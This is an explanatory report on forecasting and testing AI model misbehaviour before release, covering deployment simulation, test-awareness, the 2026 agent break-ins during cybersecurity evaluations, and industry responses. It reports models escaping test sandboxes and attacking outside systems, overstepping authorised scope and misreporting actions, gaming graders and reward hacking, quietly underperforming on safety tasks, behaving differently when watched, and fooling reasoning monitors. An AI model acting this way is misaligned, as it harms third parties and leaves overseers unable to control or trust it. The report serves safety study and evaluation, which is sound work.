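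To find the source of the errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use as well as from its predecessor's. If the simulated rate still differed from the real one on conversations from the same period, the simulation had to be unrealistic, since the conversations had not changed. Unrealistic simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team thinks the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies with different software from the public product, which it has since corrected. If so, later forecasts should be considerably better.

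### New faults and very rare ones

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a simulation can reveal a fault nobody was looking for. OpenAI was not tracking the behaviour when it first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automatic search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and showed that it would have found the behaviour before release. The older model's conversations contained no calculator hacking, but GPT-5.1 did it when given the same questions.

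This is one example, found in hindsight, of a fairly common fault. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour that the simulation had missed. The search could reliably detect only faults that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if it never overlooked a type that appeared ten times or more.

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations. The researchers suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does. That would help with rare failures of a kind they know how to provoke.

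Agents are harder to test because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the response to each command. At first, when a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of that conversation, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the third model couldn't tell the difference.

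OpenAI developed this version using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, and now uses it in release decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### How models recognise tests

A test is misleading if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently. Most ordinary tests are easy to recognise. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 transcripts from six groups of standard tests and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the tests in every group. It seemed to rely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the real conversations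 it labelled as tests came from people who were trying out the model or doing homework.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. OpenAI therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. GPT-5.2 reasoned about graders or monitoring in 62% to 76% of cases in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

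This habit can develop without anyone training for it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces it through the training of o3, an earlier model. During reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of that training used alignment tests. This is probably because working out what a grader will reward helps a model score well on almost any task. In one exercise, o3 reasoned that it should obey an instruction not to use code because someone might be monitoring it. A model that behaves well for that reason may stop doing so when it thinks it isn't being monitored.

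Further training can remove a model's written reasoning about graders and oversight without making clear why its behaviour improved. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, such reasoning fell from 55% of cases to 3% by the time of release, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

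Newer models have not made testing easier. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about graders and oversight in tests more often than GPT-5.5. According to a forum thread by Ivanov, the testing organisation Apollo Research said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model was aware of being tested.

Researchers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes a way to reword test prompts so that they look more like real use while keeping their meaning. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that adding a vector to a model's activations can suppress its awareness of being tested. That experiment used a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests, so they knew how it should behave outside them. A developer testing a commercial model would not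 have that knowledge to check the results against.

Deployment simulation mostly avoids the problem because its conversations are real up to the last reply. But models may still suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, according to a comment on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so suspicion may be most common in the situations testers most want to observe.

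The simulation also depends on reading the model's reasoning. To decide whether a model invented a fact or made a mistake, the grader checks whether the model's reasoning showed that it knew better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a forecast could show less deception only because the grader has become worse at spotting it.

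### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered them by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the rates in private data. 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the three most recent models, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent conversations. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in the old conversations as it had in real use.

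Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error in estimates of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but estimates of how often a model hid its uncertainty became about three times worse.

Predictions from public data were much less accurate for behaviours connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the public conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting, so they would reveal little about risks such as a coding agent deleting files.

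Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Everyday conversations may therefore reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. But Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts, in which case the agreement would be little evidence of a link to serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share any such bias.

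An outsider who tests a company's models with WildChat can't tell how accurate the estimates are, because checking them requires the company's private data. OpenAI has checked the estimates for its own models, and other developers could do the same without publishing any conversations.

### New abilities and new uses

All of these forecasts depend on a sample of what people will ask, and they are most reliable for the kinds of failure that requests in the sample can already trigger. Importance sampling can estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer, even one as rare as once in 10,000 tries, but only after someone has thought of the request. Deployment simulation requires less foresight, but it replays requests made to an older model, and people ask for different things when a new model can do more.

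The way people use a model can change a good deal even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. The four releases in the study were fairly similar, and the researchers caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

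OpenAI encountered such a jump with a model built to work on its own for long periods. After several incidents during internal use, OpenAI paused that use and rebuilt the safeguards to track whole sequences of actions, since steps that are each permitted on their own can together produce a forbidden result. It concluded that tests should run for as long as the model's real tasks do, and wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on these tests made it safer in actual use, but OpenAI could write them only because the failures had already happened.

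## The 2026 agent break-ins and a model withheld before release

Tests can cause incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model could attack computers if told to.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

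These were test runs with reduced safeguards, not ordinary customer use. To measure what a model can do, a developer has to switch off the filters that would normally block it. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used in the public versions. They were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

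The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times and found irregularities in 10 runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so other testers had only a few days to learn from OpenAI's disclosure.

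### How Anthropic found its incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

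Microsoft and OpenAI learned about Bing's hostility and ChatGPT's flattery from users, but a company that waited for complaints might still not know about the agent break-ins. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because another company had published an embarrassing report and an outside investigator needed the records.

### The first diagnosis and its correction

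In July, Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been given wrong information about the internet connection, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. On this view, the main fix was to seal the test environment and monitor it better.

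In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment in which it largely withdrew this diagnosis and identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

The new evidence came mainly from resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a point partway through an incident, sometimes after editing the information it had been given, and recorded whether it acted differently.

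| Model | Account in July | What Anthropic added in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected the systems were real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation | Stronger hints that they were real barely changed its actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it recognised a real target | Continued in most reruns, so the stop may have been luck |
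| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real target and continued | Continued much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of output from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to read these as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to interpret correctly when it had no task to finish.

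Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It had wanted to publish quickly, which was reasonable because an early report let other developers start checking their own records, but the early diagnosis would have supported too shallow a fix. Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests would have prevented these four incidents, but isolation would not have stopped a model from behaving this way whenever the isolation failed.

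Anthropic also qualified its findings by noting that each run involved a single copy of Claude, which worked on its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### Why pre-release testing missed the danger

Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of both faults. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing after earlier calling the practice unethical. Yet Anthropic's pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. No earlier test had put a model in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

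Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

The failure appeared far less often in the records. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A tester who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. In the new test, two runs would have a 96% chance of showing the failure at least once. Running many more ordinary tests would have been a poor way to find the failure, because it was rare in testing as a whole but very common in one kind of situation.

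Anthropic could plausibly have anticipated an impossible task inside a cybersecurity test. Misconfigured exercises are a familiar engineering problem, and the company had spent months removing training tasks that a model could not complete without cheating, because such tasks contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. However, the researchers designed the test after reading the transcripts, which makes the idea look more obvious than it was.

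Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action in about 30% of runs. That looks like a large improvement, but the remaining 30% is hard to interpret because in each of those runs the models first wrote, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might stop if the system were real, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too.

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a test kept out of training, which may explain part of the improvement. But a developer that doesn't know why a fault arose can't be confident that the next model will be free of it.

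### What Anthropic changed around the models

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the repairs outside the model. The company installed a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task, and alerts a person. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August.

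It also asked outside testers to start checking before each test that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. It asked them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the description would have been wrong.

Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors detected such behaviour reliably, and the filters on the public version of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Separate monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken and often repeated claim that everything was simulated.

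### Prevention that was already under way

Anthropic had been working on related faults for months before it knew of any break-in. In February 2026 it noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version, so no users encountered the fault.

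By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable scoring to broken tasks, and restored them only after repair. Some flawed ones still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

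Anthropic started a large security effort the same month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The company had correctly predicted that more capable models would strain its defences, but it overlooked evaluations, especially third-party evaluations, where the incidents happened.

To test how much the work on training had achieved, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

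This is good evidence that exploitable training tasks can cause serious misbehaviour and are therefore worth removing. It is weaker evidence about how much the April freeze achieved, because the experimental model trained only on exploitable environments, whereas nearly nine in ten environments in Anthropic's normal mix had passed review. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred.

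### OpenAI's pause and its incident-derived test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it tightened isolation, monitoring and its standards for alignment. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown both to the incident and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

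OpenAI also looked for escape routes that no model had yet used. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments for training and testing and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found several ways through, including new paths to the internet. Although an incident prompted this research, it was anticipatory and covered more than the one route the July models took.

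OpenAI wrote a test for the models themselves, based on the incident. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation running at the time and added honeypots, which are tempting targets, to the surrounding security infrastructure. A model failed if it attacked a honeypot instead of doing the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypots in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately.

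The fall from 56% to zero is impressive, but the post doesn't give the number of tests, so the true rate may be above zero. By the rule of three, 100 tests without an attempt could still mean a true rate of up to 3%. A developer may run such evaluations many thousands of times, so even a low rate could produce many attempts.

### A different simulation, a different result

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release on 3 September. It also based its test on the summer's incidents, including those at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. The institute asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, then measured whether the model would go beyond the exercise and launch a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on). A single language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing could reach a real system, and the institute turned off the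 filters that would normally block such actions.

Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds that this rate was higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute therefore found Astra worse than Sol at staying within limits, whereas OpenAI's test had found it far better.

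Astra had also done better in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks. Gooding (2026) gives the exact numbers in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, honeypots | Attacking nearby security infrastructure | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI, 54,218 coding tasks | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 73 flags | 34 flags |
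| AI Security Institute, simulated evaluations | An unsanctioned supply-chain attack | Lower than Astra | 29.2% |

All three results can be correct. Astra may have learned to respect the boundaries that OpenAI focused on, such as explicit security restrictions, without applying the same restraint to outsiders' software. That would fit Anthropic's finding that training on one kind of dilemma transfers poorly to others. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have abandoned or never attempted.

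Or the simulation may have distorted the institute's result, since the model often seemed aware that it was in one, and attacking an imaginary target harms nobody. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked "targets it stated were real" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Similarly, Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation turned out to be a poor predictor of what it would do.

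The contrast shows that a model can pass a test built on its developer's own incident and still have much of the underlying problem. If OpenAI had relied on the honeypots alone, it would have had no sign of this. The 29.2% does not measure how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for anything similar.

OpenAI probably knew about the behaviour when it released Astra, since the day after the launch Gooding was writing about supply-chain attacks in tests. The company relied on other safeguards to contain the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitors can stop actions that seem unauthorised, but they also sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

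The same document warned that Astra could escape notice when testers told it to deliberately underperform. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had quietly underperformed on real safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. OpenAI had foreseen the weakness in its monitoring but found this example only after release. A test for honeypots could not have revealed the problem, because the model was doing too little rather than too much.

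### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had cancelled the release. According to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond what it was asked without checking back for directions.

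Overstepping and misreporting are worse together than either is alone. When an agent oversteps and admits it, the user can often repair the damage, for example by restoring a deleted folder from a backup, but if the agent misreports what it did, the user has no reason to look for damage.

OpenAI decided to withhold the model, apparently without any outside body requiring it. Jackson thinks this was the right decision and credits the company for cancelling a launch just before its developer conference. But he argues that no private company should decide alone, because each has a financial reason to release its best model and competitors may not show the same restraint. He also particularly distrusts OpenAI, which seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

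OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 while working on that model's faults, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute tested the new model's abilities with its safeguards off, the model broke into the institute's hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts. The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because the institute asked for the attack, the result doesn't show whether OpenAI corrected the faults of GPT-6.1, but a model with these abilities could do more harm if those faults remain.

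### Whether the earlier incidents made this possible

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 before any customer could use it, so this was prevention. The summer's incidents seem to have helped OpenAI do this. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company raised its alignment thresholds, paid special attention to whether models stay within their authorised scope, and introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. GPT-6.1 fell short in two areas, one of which was staying within its authorised scope.

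However, OpenAI could measure these faults without waiting for an incident. It had tests for deception by April 2025, and it released GPT-5.6 knowing that the model overstepped more often than its predecessor. Between that release and September, the company's willingness to act on poor test results changed more than its ability to detect the faults.

A model at the Critical level can do far more damage by overstepping than GPT-5.6 could, so a careful company would have raised its standards even without the summer's incidents. OpenAI cited both the incidents and the greater potential for damage as reasons for its August slowdown, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more in September. OpenAI also did not apply its new caution to everything. In August, a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, it updated ChatGPT's default models despite a worse result on simulated conversations about self-harm.

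Anthropic's February rollback is a clearer example of prevention without a preceding incident. Staff watching for warning signs saw them during training and lost three days correcting the problem. But the company also drew on experience. It had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it had noticed only late in training.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

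Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows the limits of that arrangement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including a version without safeguards and its full written reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account before publication.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model, even with better access, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator who sees only the model can't check those procedures. The argument is convincing for these incidents, though Apollo Research has an interest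 in the conclusion because it does external testing itself.

OpenAI has moved its own checks earlier for a similar reason. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would apply months before there was a product to release.

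METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents goes further than its June evaluation. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced a broader arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports.

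OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.
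- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce's review is directly relevant to decisions like the one about GPT-6.1. OpenAI withheld that model because it did badly on the company's own tests, and would presumably release another that did well on them. The honeypot test and the institute's simulation disagreed about Astra, so it matters whether someone independent has checked what the internal tests can detect.

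In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Evaluators working within an agreed scope can miss a fault just outside it, as Anthropic did when its security effort overlooked third-party tests.

Access also doesn't give the assessors power over whether a model is trained or released, which OpenAI and Anthropic still decide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The assessors can publish what they find, which makes it harder for a company to ignore a warning quietly.

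## Whether competition rewards prevention

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals could still sell their own models. Whether companies keep withholding models depends partly on whether the market rewards them for it. There are economic arguments for expecting either outcome.

### Why markets might only react

A customer notices when a chatbot invents a refund rule, but not when the developer's testing has prevented this. To a buyer, a carefully tested model looks the same as a carelessly tested one that hasn't failed yet. After weeks of testing, the careful developer has little to advertise, whereas a higher score in coding or mathematics is easy to announce.

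Early release also wins users, who get used to a product, build their own software around it and become reluctant to switch. Companies are defending short leads. *How will OpenAI compete?*, an essay on the company's strategy, describes about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent models, which overtake one another every few weeks.

People and companies that neither sold nor bought an AI system also bear part of the harm it causes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in which Hugging Face had no part. Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of this harm, but often only a small share.

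### Why markets might reward prevention

AI companies mostly charge by subscription or by use, so a disappointed customer can leave next month, taking years of future payments with them. A bad reputation also spreads between products. A business that has lost files because of a company's coding agent will hesitate to let the same company's agent run its payroll. Large buyers can test a product before they rely on it, as Nubank does with simulated customer conversations. Withdrawing a new version of a product takes engineers' time, brings bad publicity and removes the version's improvements.

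The cost of withdrawing a faulty product gives companies less reason to prevent failures in AI than in most physical goods, because AI is cheaper to repair after release. A carmaker with faulty brakes may have to bring in every car for repair, but OpenAI took about a day to replace the flattering version of ChatGPT, and Waymo corrected its cars with a software update.

Both arguments can be correct, because they apply to different faults. In a hypothetical example, a developer can run three tests before a release, and each would delay the release, costing the developer $20 million in customers lost to rivals. The developer's own loss from a fault includes departing customers, repairs and compensation.

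| Fault the test looks for | Fall in the chance of the fault | Developer's loss from the fault | Total harm from the fault | Developer's expected saving | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent wrong answers | 50 points | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Flattery that users enjoy | 50 points | $10 million | $100 million | $5 million | $50 million |
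| Break-ins at other companies | 1 point | $1 billion | $50 billion | $10 million | $500 million |

The developer runs only the first test, although each of the three prevents more harm than the delay costs. The delay also costs society well under $20 million, because most customers who leave get a similar model from someone else.

If every rival has to run the same tests, customers can't leave for a company that skipped them. The delay might then cost the developer only $4 million, and it would choose to run all three. This is the economic argument for shared safety rules, and it holds even if every developer is careful and honest.

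The two views predict different behaviour:

| | If markets mainly react | If markets reward prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Shrinks when rivals are close | Holds steady, or grows as models become riskier |
| Safety promises | Depend on what rivals do | Hold whatever rivals do |
| Delays | Follow incidents | Also happen without one |
| Reliability | Lags behind abilities that buyers can compare | Keeps pace with them |

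### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, while some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

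That reply has some merit, because a program can hold in minutes conversations that once took testers weeks. But automation speeds up only the tests that someone has already designed. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. The same month, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users had preferred it in an A/B test, and no automated test had checked it for flattery.

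Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the clause weakens OpenAI's commitment, most of all when a competitor has just released a system without adequate safeguards.

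Rivals also influence when OpenAI releases models. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5.2, released that December, as the first part of a counterattack on competitors, and quoted Altman as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." This doesn't show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less than it otherwise would have, but it does show the pressure a safety team would face if it asked to delay a release by a month.

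In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's capacity to control them. The reason given in the new policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, was that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

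Anthropic's reason concerns safety, not profit, and it may be sound. If a careful company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the careless one will control the most capable model. But the argument assumes that the company pausing is more careful than those that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. The change also removed a promise that outsiders could have held Anthropic to, though the company remained free to pause.

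The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 on testing time and promises mostly fits the view that markets react. But it comes from just two companies, and the report on testing times relied on unnamed sources.

### The delays of 2026

Events later in 2026 are harder to explain if the market only reacts to incidents. Some of the delays did follow incidents. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in, and another pause came in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But according to Axios, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because of the model's test results, as the Preparedness Framework required. So OpenAI followed a rule it had written for itself years earlier, even under pressure and despite the clause about rivals.

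Anthropic provides the clearest case of a delay without an incident. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. But the company knew of four break-ins by then, so it is hard to call the decision independent of them.

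It's less clear that customers influenced these decisions, and employees may have mattered more. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several who had recently left, including the head of safety systems. Skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find work at a rival, so losing them puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

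Amodei (2026) describes a similar mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top" and adds that customers sometimes have the same effect.

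Recruits are better placed than customers to reward prevention, since they know the field and can ask about a company's procedures in interviews. But their influence may be less reliable than Amodei suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices whether or not those practices decided their choice. He also argues that a company racing to set a good example still speeds up the race, which isn't worth it if the example falls well short of what safety requires.

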